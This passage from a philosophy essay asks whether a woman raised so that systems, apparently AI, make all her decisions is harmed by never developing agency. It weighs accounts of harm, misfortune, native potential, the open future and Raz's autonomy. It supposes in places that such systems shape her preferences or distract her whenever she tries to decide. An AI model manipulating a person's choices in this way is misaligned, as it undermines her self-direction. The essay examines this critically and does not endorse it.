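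Rabenberg argues that a clash with the will is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. It isn't necessary, because mice can be harmed and probably have no wills. Breaking a man's arm also harms him even if he is so depressed that he wills nothing, and so has no will for the broken arm to oppose. A clash isn't sufficient either, because a parent who orders a child out of the mud frustrates the child's will without harming her. The depressed man is the most relevant case here, because if he can be harmed, a person's failure to will anything different doesn't show that she is unharmed. But we already know that a broken arm is bad, and we can't assume that Cleo's condition is bad without begging the question.

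*Harm as negative prudential value* proposes a related account that also covers mice. On this account, a harm is something that has significant negative value from the creature's own perspective, or would have it if the creature knew about it and could make the relevant judgement. The second part covers people who can't appreciate what is happening to them, such as a severely cognitively impaired man whom researchers exploit without causing him discomfort. To apply it to Cleo, we have to imagine her able to judge her lack of agency while remaining the same person. She would still be content if we only gave her more information. If we gave her Ann's experience of making decisions, she might be appalled, but she would also have acquired many of Ann's values, and it is unclear whether the judgement would still be Cleo's.

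### Bad states and missing goods

Someone who thinks Cleo is fine can object that pain is a bad state, whereas a lack of agency is only the absence of a good one. Her lack of agency, like her lack of talent for chess, may make her life less good than it could have been, but not put her in a bad condition.

Which description is right matters because Shiffrin and Harman both think that inflicting a harm is much harder to justify than failing to provide a benefit. Shiffrin points out that a rescuer may break someone's arm to save her life, but it would be wrong for a surgeon to break a healthy patient's arm without her consent, even during an operation that would greatly benefit her. Cleo's parents resemble that surgeon if lacking agency is a harm, but if it is only a missing good, they chose one benefit for her over another, as parents do when they choose piano lessons over violin lessons.

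Harman treats congenital blindness as a bad state, though it too is an absence. A child born blind has lost nothing and may not feel that anything is missing. So if Harman is right about blindness, Cleo's lack of agency can't be ruled out as a bad state merely because it is an absence.

Many disabled people, however, reject this description of their own condition. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. It can be bad in some respects, but so can many ordinary features of people's bodies. Men can't bear children, for example, and nobody pities them for it. Barnes thinks much of what is bad about being disabled comes from how society treats disabled people. If she is right, "disability" shouldn't be on Harman's list, and blindness is no longer a clear example of an absence that is bad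 in itself.

It doesn't follow that Cleo is fine, because Barnes makes this claim only about physical disabilities, and blind people direct their own lives as much as anyone else. Disabled campaigners for independent living have fought for decades to decide where they live and who helps them. They could consistently hold that having no say over one's life is a bad state but being blind is not.

Shiffrin allows that the same absence can be a harm in one place and not in another. On nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, both hearing and deaf people used sign language, so deafness there may have been no harm, or a much smaller one than elsewhere. A deaf islander still couldn't hear music, and Shiffrin leaves it open whether that is a missing benefit or a significant form of estrangement from the world, which would be a harm. The same doubt applies to Kahn's example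 of the child who grows up without music.

Illiteracy is a useful test because it involves no impairment. Nobody is born able to read, and most people who ever lived never learned, so illiteracy can't be a departure from human health. Yet an adult today who can't read a medicine label or a tenancy agreement is badly off, because she needs to read such things. A medieval king with good clerks to read for him didn't have that problem. He may have lacked the pleasure of reading by himself, but this looks like a missing good rather than a bad condition.

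Cleo resembles the king, since her systems decide for her and do it well. If lacking agency were a problem only because things go wrong when one can't decide, good systems would solve it, as good clerks solved the king's problem. But the king told his clerks what to read and used what they told him for his own purposes, whereas Cleo's systems supply her purposes too. So the comparison shows how someone else's skill can replace one's own in pursuing an aim, but not whether anything can replace forming the aim oneself. If nothing can, Cleo lacks something that no service could give her, which is a good reason to think her lack is more serious than the king's. That still wouldn't show that her lack is a bad state, because the absence of an irreplaceable good can be merely an absence.

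### Being harmed without being badly off

Even if we agreed on which states are bad, a person could be harmed without being in any of them. Rabenberg gives the example of a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence. Average intelligence isn't a bad state, but the injury harms her. Similarly, a life at 80 points isn't bad, but many people would say Ben has been harmed if his agency has withered.

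Someone can also put a person in a bad state without harming her. In another of Rabenberg's examples, your arm has been torn off, and a clumsy magician gives you a new one that hurts when you raise it and often goes numb. He has put you in a bad state that you weren't in before, but surely he hasn't harmed you. Similarly, suppose an orphan would have died of neglect if a charity hadn't taken her in and raised her under full delegation. Even if her condition is bad, it doesn't follow that the charity harmed her.

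Rabenberg concludes that being harmed is something that *happens* to a person, so we need to know how she came to be in her state. If Bob was harmed on his way to the shop, something happened to him on the way, but he could have been sad the whole way without anything happening to him. It is hard to point to an event in Cleo's case, because there were only years of small adjustments, none of which left her with less agency than she had the day before. A defender of the harm claim could treat her whole upbringing as one long event, as historians treat a famine.

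Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, instead accepts two ways to suffer harm. A person suffers harm if her well-being is lower than it was before, or if she is in a state of *ill-being*, meaning that her condition is below a neutral level and so positively bad for her. The first covers the genius, and the second covers a child born with a painful disease. Unruh separates suffering harm from being harmed by someone. When a doctor can only slow a dying patient's decline, the patient suffers harm, but the doctor does not harm her.

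On this account, Ben has been harmed because he has less agency than he used to. Cleo never had more agency than she has now, so if having none is neutral rather than bad, her upbringing prevented a benefit rather than harming her. Unruh compares two cases in which someone stops a vehicle on its way to Bob. Bob suffers harm if he is in pain and the vehicle is an ambulance, but he merely misses out if it is a van with his Christmas present. Whether Cleo has been harmed therefore depends on whether agency is more like pain relief or a present.

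In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) gives two explanations for why preventing a benefit so often looks like a harm. First, preventing a benefit is often wrong, as when someone intercepts a birthday parcel and keeps it. Second, the person may have been entitled to the benefit, so withholding it seems like taking something that was already hers. Both explanations fit people's reactions to Cleo. If children are entitled to learn to run their own lives, her parents wronged her, and calling this a harm is understandable even if it isn't strictly accurate.

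The hybrid account could also find a loss in Cleo's life. In discussing why death is bad, Unruh considers Judith Jarvis Thomson's suggestion that a person's chances of good or ill affect how well off she is now. A newborn with ordinary abilities might be better off for having a self-directed life ahead of her. Cleo would then have lost something as she grew up and that life stopped being possible, even though she never had agency. But her parents meant to delegate everything from the start, so her real chance of such a life may always have been close to nil. She did have the potential for it, but potential isn't the same as a chance, so the argument works only if unused potential is good for a baby to have.

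### Gardner's causal account

Gardner rejects the non-comparative account but accepts its verdict on non-identity cases. One of Gardner's examples has the same structure as Parfit's pair of Ruth and Clare. While pregnant, Alice takes a drug that gives her child poor health, and Barbara chooses an embryo with a gene that causes the same poor health. Both women do this to win their families' sympathy. Intuitively, both have harmed their children, even though Barbara's child, like Clare's, would otherwise never have existed.

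On Gardner's "existence account", an event harms someone if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for her. A state is a harm for her if it concerns some respect in which she can be better or worse off, and she would be better off in that respect if she existed without it. So we compare Barbara's child with the same child in good health, and it doesn't matter that Barbara could not have had that child in good health.

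If agency is good for people, Cleo would be better off in that respect if she existed and had it. Her upbringing caused her to lack it, so it harmed her in that respect, even if she owes her existence to delegation and her extra comfort outweighs the harm. This is the clearest verdict in favour of harm that any of these accounts gives, but partly because the definition of harm is so broad. If being able to fly would be good for a man, then his inability to fly also harms him, though he has nobody to complain about because no one caused it. Cleo's parents did cause her condition, but parents who never buy their child a violin also cause her inability to play it. Gardner's account shows that the harm claim can survive the non-identity problem, but it doesn't show that the harm is serious.

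### How large a harm

It is easier to call a condition bad without making a comparison than to say how bad it is. Harman's account makes harm very common, since every life contains some pain. If you keep a couple late at dinner and so affect which child they conceive, you harm that child, although you have no reason to worry about it. The seriousness of the harm is what matters. Harman thinks that nothing could justify creating a child who would endure a year of total agony, while the good things in an ordinary life do justify its ordinary hardships. On this view, people disagree about deafness because they draw the line between these cases in different places. They would probably disagree about Cleo for the same reason, and Harman gives no scale for placing her case between the two.

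Harman says it is worse to harm someone who would have existed anyway, because this both causes the bad state and deprives the person of a life without it. So if Cleo's condition is bad, the adults who kept up the arrangement after her birth did something worse than those who adopted it before she was conceived, though Harman doesn't think the difference is large.

On Shiffrin's account, the size of a harm presumably depends on how wide the gulf is between a person's will and her condition. Shiffrin suggests that when something blocks a person's project, it matters how strong the obstacle is and how significant the project is to her. Nothing blocks any project of Cleo's, so on this reading she suffers no harm. On the other reading, the gulf consists of her will having no part in directing her life, so it covers everything significant she has ever done, and the harm is enormous.

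Unruh's formula for losses multiplies the well-being lost by how long it stays lost. If Ben loses 25 points of agency for forty years, the harm comes to 1,000. Unruh considers the formula too simple but thinks any measure should count both amount and duration. She also warns against offsetting a person's loss against the good they still enjoy. Someone who fell from 15 points to 5 would then have a total of minus 5, the same as someone who has been at minus 5 all his life, though the second person is clearly worse off. Ben can therefore have suffered a large loss and still be doing well. The formula gives zero for Cleo because she has no earlier level to subtract from.

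To get any other figure for Cleo, we would have to estimate how far below neutral she is, or how much better off she would be with agency. Gardner's account points to the second, which would give 25 points on the scale used for Ann. But this assumes that Cleo would have developed as much agency as Ann did and benefited as much from it.

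## Abilities a person could have developed but never did

Measuring Cleo against the agency she would have developed in Ann's family assumes that what she could have become matters. That doesn't always matter, since nobody pities Ann for not being a dentist, but it does in Nagel's example of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant.

The man has no worries, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Most people would call this a terrible misfortune, above all for him, even though he doesn't mind it. Yet he was in the same condition at three months old, except that he was smaller. If nobody pitied him then, it is unclear why anyone should pity him now.

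Nagel replies that the misfortune is the intelligent adult's, and that a contented infant isn't unfortunate. To see the misfortune, we have to consider the person he was and the person he could be now, not just the oversized baby.

The example applies to Ben, though his case is much milder. By seventy he may no longer know how to plan a month. A visitor who saw only his pleasant afternoons would not pity him, but someone who had known him at thirty-nine might. Unlike the injured man, Ben chose his condition and still has his memory, language and friends.

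The argument covers Cleo only if it doesn't depend on her having once been more capable. Nagel suggests that most good and ill fortune belongs to a person identified by "his history and his possibilities", rather than merely by his state at the moment. Cleo has never had agency, but she could once have developed it. Nagel holds that one person's possible lives can branch from a common beginning. Cleo's actual life and the life she would have had in Ann's family both begin with the same newborn.

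This makes the missed life *hers*, but it doesn't make missing it a misfortune. Nagel admits that a possibility must be possible enough before its loss counts as a misfortune. Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and people generally regard only Keats's death as tragic. Agency was as close to Cleo as those extra years were to Keats in that she was born with everything an ordinary childhood builds on, but it was remote in that hardly anyone around her acquired it. Nagel's remark that blindness is no misfortune for a mole raises the same doubt about anything a whole society lacks.

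The injured man has both a history and possibilities, so we can't learn from his case whether possibilities alone are enough for harm. We need to consider someone who could have developed an ability but never did.

### Four standards for being badly off

McMahan (1996) uses such a case in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* to choose between four standards for judging whether someone is badly off. The paper asks whether people born with very severe cognitive impairments are badly off in a way that entitles them to compensation. The standards also apply to Cleo, though she has no impairment.

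McMahan distinguishes being badly off from having a low level of well-being. A contented dog's level is fairly low, because it can't have deep friendships, learn much or achieve anything difficult. But it isn't badly off, since it has a good life for a dog, and few people would pity it for being a dog. A human adult with the same level of well-being would be very badly off. So how badly off someone is depends on how her level compares with some standard. Cleo's level is 80 points, and we need the standard to know whether that is good or bad for her.

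On the *Species Norm Account*, a being is badly off if its well-being is far below the higher levels that its species' characteristic capacities make possible. McMahan's counterexample is the Superchimp, a chimpanzee that scientists have engineered to have the mind of a ten-year-old child. Brain damage later reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. By the species standard it is no worse off than they are, but McMahan thinks it is clearly in an unfortunate state, as a child would be after a comparable injury. McMahan also imagines Superchimps breeding until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. Their minds would then become the norm for the species, and ordinary chimpanzees would become badly off although nothing in their own lives had changed. McMahan finds this absurd.

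McMahan adds in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* (2009) that appealing to the species norm begs the question. Someone without a bad trait that nearly all humans share departs from the human norm, but nobody thinks she is worse off for it. Defenders of the account must already have decided which departures are bad. If that is right, we can't show that Cleo is badly off just by pointing out that human adults typically run their own lives.

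On the *Individual Possibility Account*, how well off an individual is depends on how they compare with the highest capacities they could have been born with the potential to develop. An ordinary dog could not have been born much cleverer than it is, but a person whose impairment came from an accident in the womb could have been. Some impairments, however, have genetic causes so fundamental that without them a different person would have been born. Of two people with the same impairment, one could therefore count as badly off and the other not, just because their impairments had different causes. The account also implies that if genetic engineers could raise inborn capacities without changing who someone is, every dog and every ordinary human being would be badly off.

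On the *Peak Capacity Account*, the standard is the highest capacities the individual has ever had. McMahan imagines that the philosopher Bertrand Russell has a stroke that leaves him with about as much well-being as a contented dog. By this standard, Russell is very badly off because his well-being is so far below what he was once capable of, as is the injured Superchimp. But a baby whose brain damage stops its mind from ever developing further may always do as well as its highest capacities have allowed. The account therefore implies that the baby is never badly off, though nearly everyone would say that it has suffered a misfortune.

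Unlike the person in Nagel's example, this baby was never an intelligent adult, so only what it could have become explains why people pity it. McMahan therefore arrives at the *Native Potential Account*, on which the standard is the highest capacities the individual has achieved or had the native potential to achieve.

The table applies the four accounts to Cleo, assuming that a life without agency is much worse than a good life with it.

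| Account | What sets the standard for Cleo | Is she badly off? |
|---|---|---|
| Species Norm | Abilities characteristic of human beings | Yes |
| Individual Possibility | The greatest abilities she could have been born with the potential for | Yes, and perhaps Ann is too |
| Peak Capacity | The greatest abilities she has ever had | No |
| Native Potential | The greatest abilities she has had or was born able to develop | Yes |

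Someone who thinks Cleo is fine will question the assumption. McMahan's standards apply to a person's total well-being, so both comfort and agency count. Even if agency is worth 25 points, Cleo is only 10 points below where Ann's upbringing would have put her, and a gap that small may not make anyone badly off.

McMahan would probably expect a larger gap. In the later essay, he argues that most people wouldn't trade years of ordinary life for any number of contented years without normal mental capacities. He also cites Aristotle's remark that nobody would choose to keep a child's intellect for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. But Cleo has an adult's intellect. She can follow a difficult novel and comfort a friend, though she lacks the ability to decide how to live. McMahan's examples show how bad it would be to lack nearly everything that distinguishes an adult's mind, so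 they are a poor guide to how bad it is to lack only this ability.

### Lost, unrealised and not yet due

McMahan distinguishes three ways in which potential can be unrealised, and regards only the first two as misfortunes. The brain-damaged baby has *lost* its potential. Someone denied an education may *fail to realise* her potential, because she could have developed certain abilities and didn't. A healthy newborn has done neither, because the time to develop its abilities hasn't come. This distinction lets McMahan avoid concluding that every healthy newborn is profoundly unfortunate because it falls short of its potential.

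As a newborn, Cleo was like any other baby. At thirty, she is like the person without an education. If people can no longer learn to direct their lives after a certain age, she will eventually lose the potential to do so, as the brain-damaged baby did.

McMahan doesn't say when someone who hasn't yet developed an ability counts as having failed to develop it. Most children walk by eighteen months, but people take over their own affairs gradually, and societies disagree about when they should. Nobody would say that Cleo, at five, had failed to realise her potential for agency. This may be why it is hard to name an event that harmed her. Her condition barely changed, and if it became a misfortune, that was because she got older. The later essay suggests it may be odd that judging people by what is normal for their age has a similar consequence, but McMahan's own account has it too in Cleo's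 case.

The education example is also less decisive than it looks. McMahan offers it as an illustration, without arguing for it, and most people will agree partly because those who miss school usually suffer for it. They earn less, and officials and landlords can take advantage of them. A closer parallel to Cleo would be a woman who receives superb care, never went to school, and would have loved mathematics. Many people would still think it a pity that she never learned any, but they would be less sure that she was badly off.

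McMahan also thinks losing an ability is worse than losing only the potential for it. Repairing the baby's brain would be important, but repairing Russell's would be even more important, even if the baby had the potential to become just as capable. So McMahan revises the account to give more weight to falling short of abilities one has had than to falling equally short of one's potential.

By this rule, Ben's misfortune is worse than Cleo's. Both score 80, but Ben could have scored higher with abilities he had. This applies even in his first years of delegation, when he could still have run his own affairs. McMahan likewise thinks a Superchimp would be unfortunate if it kept its abilities but somebody kept it permanently drugged, though Ben, unlike the Superchimp, chose his arrangement.

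One reason McMahan gives for pitying Russell so much is that the stroke's result fits so badly with the rest of his life. A dull, stolid man left in the same state by the same stroke would be less badly off. Someone who thinks Cleo is fine could conclude that people in these cases mourn the break in a life, and that Cleo's life has no break. That would explain why Ben seems worse off than she does, but not why people pity the baby, who never had a life for the injury to interrupt.

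The ranking concerns how badly off Ben and Cleo are now. Over a whole life, Cleo may have missed more. If both live to eighty, Ben will have had about twenty years of adult agency and Cleo none. So someone could agree with McMahan that Ben's present condition is the greater misfortune and still prefer to have lived Ben's life.

### What counts as native potential

The Native Potential Account needs a line between abilities that a person had the potential to develop and abilities that others could only have added to her. McMahan admits that he can't draw it. Even ordinary development takes a great deal of outside help. A healthy baby who grows up in the wild without human company will have stunted abilities, but everyone would say that he had the potential for more. Yet McMahan doesn't want to say that every mouse would have the potential for conversation if surgeons learned to enlarge animals'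 brains, since that would imply that every mouse was badly off.

Many cases fall in between. If eye transplants were routine, people would readily say that someone born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. A drug that supplies a chemical missing from someone's brain seems to activate an ability that was already there. McMahan asks whether this is very different from growing new brain tissue or grafting in tissue from another brain.

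Cleo's case is much easier than these. She needed only what Ann had, which was some pocket money and adults who would let her waste it. But suppose a future tutoring program could teach any child to direct her life far more skilfully than Ann does. If a person's potential includes whatever the best possible teaching could bring out, Ann has left a lot of hers unrealised and may be badly off too. Anyone who uses potential to show that Cleo is badly off needs a definition that includes the abilities an upbringing like Ann's can develop, but not every ability that technology might bring out.

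Comparing people with their species would provide a limit, and *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau, 2015) argues that McMahan was wrong to abandon that standard. Grau doesn't think it arbitrary to say that brain damage deprives a child in a way that it doesn't deprive the Superchimp. Both can do less than they once could, but the child also falls short of a normal human life. On Grau's hybrid view, these are two kinds of deprivation, and Grau is inclined to think that someone who suffers both is worse off than someone who suffers one.

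Grau also accepts the conclusion about the breeding Superchimps, which McMahan calls absurd. If humans became far more intelligent, Grau argues, it would be reasonable to think of a child born with today's normal intelligence as deprived. McMahan's 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing* allows comparisons between a person and her nation, social class or peers when judging how fortunate she is, and Grau asks why it shouldn't also allow comparisons with the human species.

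The disagreement matters most for people born with severe impairments. Most people consider them unfortunate, but McMahan's account implies that they may not be. It matters less for Cleo, who was born with ordinary human potential and falls short of both that potential and the norm for her species. But if the norm for a species can rise, as Grau allows, it can presumably also fall. If most people were like Cleo, she might fall short only of her own potential.

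### Why agency and not the violin

Everyone leaves most of their potential unrealised. Ann could have learned to speak Hungarian, row or pick pockets, and nobody thinks she is badly off because she didn't. She wouldn't have had time to learn everything she could have anyway. Cleo has even realised a potential that Ann hasn't, which is to live almost free of worry. If only some unrealised abilities are misfortunes, we need to know which ones, and why agency is among them.

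Perfectionism in its narrower sense, as Hurka (2021) explains in *Perfectionism*, holds that certain capacities are fundamental to human nature and that the things that are good for people develop those capacities to a high degree. According to Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Hurka's own version focuses on certain physical capacities together with theoretical and practical rationality, which people use, roughly, to work out what to believe and what to do. Playing the violin is just one of many ways to develop such capacities, so a person can do without it. But practical rationality is very close to agency, so on this view Cleo would lack something central however content she was.

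A defender of Cleo's upbringing could reply that she develops other capacities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) says perfectionists needn't think one way of life is best for everybody. Some people may do best to concentrate on art, others on study or athletics. Perhaps Cleo's systems steered her into botany and she became very good at it. Her knowledge of plants would be as real as Ann's knowledge of bread. But the entry also says that many of the goods perfectionists care about require self-direction, so nobody can simply make another person achieve them. If Cleo's success in botany is less of an achievement because she didn't choose to pursue it herself, her lack of agency affects more of her life than one missing ability would.

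Wall's *Autonomy and Options* draws on an idea of Robert Nozick's that suggests another reason to value choosing. Nozick thought there might be no single best mix of friendship, work, knowledge and rest for a given person. If there were one, good enough systems could find Cleo's, and choosing for herself would only let her get it wrong. Without one, a person's individuality would consist in the particular pattern she chose and lived by, and this would be valuable in itself. Cleo lives by a pattern she didn't choose, and better systems couldn't change that. This explains why agency might be irreplaceable, but someone who thinks Cleo is fine could ask why *choosing* the pattern adds value that living by it doesn't.

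*Problems for Perfectionism* (2016) defends perfectionism but acknowledges that it has few defenders and many critics. The critics object that it ignores pleasure and preference. A strict perfectionist would count Cleo's enjoyment of her life as good for her only where it helped to develop her capacities, which is about as hard to believe as the hedonist's view that only enjoyment counts.

Critics also doubt that perfectionists can say what human nature is. If it consists of what only humans can do, it may include trivial or cruel things, and Fletcher notes in *Perfectionist theories of well-being* that human nature might not exist if no capacity turned out to be unique to humans. Hurka relies instead on the capacities that are essential to humans as living things. But McMahan points out in his later essay that some human beings lack the higher mental capacities and even the potential for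 them, so these capacities can't be essential to being human. According to the 1996 paper, Hurka's theory implies that such people are not members of the human species, which few people will accept.

Even if Hurka is right about human nature, Cleo's case is less clear than Ben's. As Fletcher states the criterion, it is good for people to develop and exercise their essential capacities, and bad for them when those capacities diminish. Ben's capacity has diminished through disuse, which is bad for him. Cleo's never developed, so she lacks something good, but this criterion alone doesn't imply that her condition is bad. Perfectionism gives a reason to rank agency above the violin, but a defender of Cleo's upbringing can still say that, in lacking agency, she is only missing a good.

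### The right to an open future

Parents may owe their child the chance to develop agency even if she would have been just as well off without it. In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that every child has a "right to an open future". Adults have rights that young children can't yet exercise, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg thought children hold these rights *in trust*, which means adults must save them for the child, and that an adult could violate them before the child is able to exercise them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would already be violating her right to walk there when she is older.

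An upbringing can have a similar effect without any injury. Suppose a girl's parents teach her to farm and nothing else. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) recounts Feinberg's view that an impartial court should aim to send children into the adult world with as many opportunities as possible, and this girl will have only one. She may grow up to love farming, but on Feinberg's view that doesn't undo the violation, which happened when adults closed off her other options before she could choose among them. Cleo's contentment would be no defence for her parents either. Like the child born into slavery in Kavka's example, she could have a complaint without being worse off.

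How strong a complaint depends on what the right includes. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, distinguishes three versions:

- The strong version requires adults to keep as many options open as possible.
- The moderate version requires them to leave the child a reasonable range of options and skills.
- The weak version protects only the development of the capacities she will need to make her own choices.

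Feinberg's wording sometimes suggests the strong version, but Millum shows that this version would condemn ordinary parents. Suppose a sect admits only people it baptised as infants, and a father turns down its offer to baptise his daughter. He has permanently closed an option for her. A mother comes close to doing the same if she takes a job in another city, where her musical son's new school has no music lessons. Neither parent seems to violate the child's rights. And if parents had to provide every option as well as leave it open, the right to political speech alone could oblige them to supply a newspaper and a television channel.

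Millum finds the moderate version sensible but thinks it leaves the difficult question unanswered. Feinberg's argument was attractive because it seemed to derive what children are owed from adult rights that nearly everyone accepts. If only some options matter, we need another argument to establish which ones.

This criticism does little to help Cleo's parents. Cleo lacks the ability to use her options, and even the weak version protects that ability. Millum accepts that children have a claim to develop into people who can exercise their rights, and believes most philosophers do too. Millum also notes that a child may need opportunities to practise a capacity to develop it at all, as with learning to speak. If learning to decide is similar, Cleo was entitled to make at least some important decisions as a child.

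The critics also question whether Feinberg gave good grounds for any version. Cutting off a baby's legs violates her *present* right to her own body and would be wrong even if she were never going to walk, so her future right to walk may add nothing to our judgement of the case. Nobody injured Cleo in a comparable way.

Millum also objects that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no decisions to respect, and her future right to decide doesn't imply that others must not decide for her until then.

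Cleo's case raises a further difficulty for Feinberg, who wanted to protect the self-determining adult that the child will become. Under full delegation Cleo never becomes one, so there is no later person whose choices her parents made in advance. But it would be odd if parents could avoid violating the right by preventing agency more thoroughly. The baby in Feinberg's example will never walk either, and that is what is wrong with cutting off her legs. The right must therefore belong to the child because of what she *could* become, and anyone who relies on it has to say what counts as her potential.

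Not everything that Cleo's systems did would violate such a right. Adults have no general right that others leave their preferences alone, so Millum argues that parents don't violate a child's future rights merely by shaping what she wants. But the method matters, since it is fine to put someone off whisky by explaining the risk of cancer but not by hypnotising him without his consent. Parents who brainwashed a child until she couldn't think for herself would wrong her by stunting her ability to choose. By this reasoning, the systems could freely encourage Cleo's interest in gardening, but distracting her whenever she tried to make a decision would be much harder to defend.

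*No right to an open future* argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind, and that the sound claims people make in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. If Cleo's claim rests on her interests, we have to know whether agency would have been good for her, a question Feinberg's right seemed to let us avoid. Feinberg offered two possible grounds for the right, lifelong well-being and sovereignty over one's own life. If the ground is well-being, Cleo's contentment counts in her parents' favour after all. If it is sovereignty, they may have wronged her even if agency would not have benefited her, but that wouldn't show that her life goes badly.

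## When everyone in a society lacks the same thing

We easily feel sorry for Cleo when we can compare her with Ann. But suppose nobody like Ann is left, and everyone Cleo has ever met, including her parents, teachers and friends, grew up under full delegation. People seldom call something a misfortune if everybody shares it, and they may be right not to.

### Moles, and walking on walls

Nagel wants to know whether death is always a misfortune. Since everyone dies, he asks whether a limitation that is normal for a whole species can be a misfortune. He writes that blindness isn't a misfortune for a mole, and wouldn't be for a man if humans were naturally blind. He adds that a mole can't appreciate sight, whereas life has made people familiar with the goods that death takes from them. In this respect Cleo is closer to the mole, because she has almost no experience of directing her life.

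People would be better off if they could fly or walk on walls. McMahan points out that nobody seems unfortunate for lacking these powers, because nobody has them. If enough people learned to walk on walls, those who couldn't might start to feel unfortunate.

McMahan explains this by the groups that people compare themselves with. Someone among the poorest tenth of Americans can reasonably feel unfortunate even if she is better off than 95% of the world's population, because she compares herself with other Americans. If you woke up to find that everyone else had become far cleverer overnight, you would be lonely, find it hard to compete, and feel that you had missed a benefit everyone else had received. But if you lived in a small, isolated colony on a distant planet and heard that people on Earth had become cleverer, you probably wouldn't think that you and the other colonists had suddenly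 become unfortunate.

Cleo is like the colonist. She may have read about people like Ann, but she compares herself with her friends, and she has everything they have.

However, no upbringing would let a person walk on walls, whereas Ann's upbringing would have given Cleo agency. Nagel's example concerns people who are blind by *nature*. If a society blindfolded every baby and never took the blindfolds off, few of us would deny that its members suffered a misfortune just because they all shared it. McMahan's preferred standard, a person's native potential, fits both cases without comparing people, because nobody is born with the potential to walk on walls, but the blindfolded babies could have learned to see.

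A lack can also become so common that it seems natural. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would be surprised by a swollen neck in the Alps, where goitres were common. The usual cause was a shortage of iodine, which can also stunt children's mental development. The people there needed iodine, however many of their neighbours also lacked it.

### Misfortunes that everyone shares

Nagel doubts that a condition stops being bad when it is normal. If everyone inevitably died after six months of physical agony, he says, that would not make the prospect any less unpleasant. He asks why a deprivation should be any different. Dying at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years, and he suggests that as things are, it may just be "a more widespread tragedy".

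A deprivation might be different from agony, which hurts however many others are suffering it. Cleo doesn't feel her lack of agency at all. Nagel's argument about death relies on the fact that people experience their own lives as open-ended. A woman of eighty can know that nobody lives to 150 and still see no point at which more life would stop being good for her. Cleo has no comparable sense that she could be running her own life. Nagel's argument applies to her only if she can be deprived of a good she has never seen as possible for herself.

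McMahan argues that being unfortunate can't mean having less well-being than is normal at the time. In some periods of history life really was nasty, brutish and short, and we want to say that virtually everyone alive then was unfortunate, which would be impossible on that definition. But people in those periods were often hungry, ill or afraid, so they had many reasons to complain. The example shows that a whole society can be badly off, but not that it can be badly off and perfectly content.

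McMahan also gives a reason not to rely on comparisons with one's neighbours. People compare themselves with whichever group they happen to identify with, and he thinks this is too arbitrary to determine what anyone is owed as a matter of justice. Even if nobody in Cleo's society would pity her, we can't conclude that her life is going well, because their pity depends on whom they compare her with.

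### Raz on societies that require autonomy

Besides keeping people from noticing that they lack agency, a society might be organised so that they don't need it. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, contains ideas that could support this argument.

For Raz, an autonomous person is part-author of her own life. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that this requires the relevant abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning that others don't coerce or manipulate her. But Raz doesn't think a good life requires autonomy in every society. People need it when their society is built around it, because then "there is no other way to prosper".

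Ann's town is such a place. Adults there have to find their own work, partners and homes, and someone who relied on her elders to arrange these things would go without them for a long time. The town's institutions also presuppose choice. Penner mentions marriage, which may mean something very different to us than it did to our ancestors. A couple matched by their families could have a good marriage by the standards of a society where everyone married that way, but this would be much harder in a town where people think of marriage as two people choosing each other.

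Cleo would therefore do badly in Ann's town but might flourish in her own society. Agency would be like the ability to drive, which is nearly essential in a town without buses but of little use in Venice.

Ann, though, might do badly in Cleo's society. Wall quotes Raz's view that the more deeply people have committed themselves to their projects, the less able they are to exchange them for others. Wall gives the example of a man who has organised his life around a family farm and loses that way of life when market pressure drives such farms out of business. If a society moved to full delegation, people like Ann could similarly lose the life they had chosen. On this view, the change might harm the generation that lived through it, but not the one that grew up afterwards.

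### Criticisms of Raz

One objection is that Raz makes well-being depend too much on what a society values. If people can find value only in what those around them value, they seem to have no independent standard for criticising a bad society. Raz can reply that social practices make some values available without making everything people admire valuable. Nobody can be good at chess in a society without chess, but a society that admires cruelty doesn't make cruelty good. This reply seems right, but it means that Cleo's society can't make her life good just by approving of it.

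Wall assumes rather than concludes that autonomy is good for people whatever their attitude to it, but an example makes the assumption more attractive. Someone always gets what she would have chosen, and gets it *because* she would have chosen it, but never has any control over it. Wall thinks her life lacks something, even though it satisfies her. Cleo's life under well-designed systems would be very similar, except that the systems also shaped what she would choose. A defender of Raz could answer that people who live in a society built around choosing will naturally see a lack of control as a defect.

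It is also unclear how large a "society" has to be. The Old Order Amish live in the United States, where most people expect to choose their own way of life, but Wall says their community doesn't support autonomy. Many of them seem to live well. If they live well because they have built their own environment, a small community is enough to change what its members need. Parents in Ann's town could then defend raising a child like Cleo, as long as she grew up among like-minded families and never had to leave.

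Wall uses the Amish to criticise Raz's test for whether someone has enough options to be autonomous. Under this test, a person has enough options if she can exercise all the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving around, stimulating the senses, and engaging their imagination and affection. Wall objects that the Amish community passes. Cleo's would pass too, since she has a garden, novels and friends. Her upbringing would fail the test only if people also have an innate drive to decide things for themselves.

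Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. Ann's choice to open a bakery added value to her life because baking bread is worthwhile, but if she had chosen to spend those years on something worthless, choosing it would have added nothing. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that this claim is too strong. If deciding has some value even when people decide badly, a society can't fully make up for people's lack of choice by making sure they all spend their time on good things.

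### What an AI-run society could offer instead

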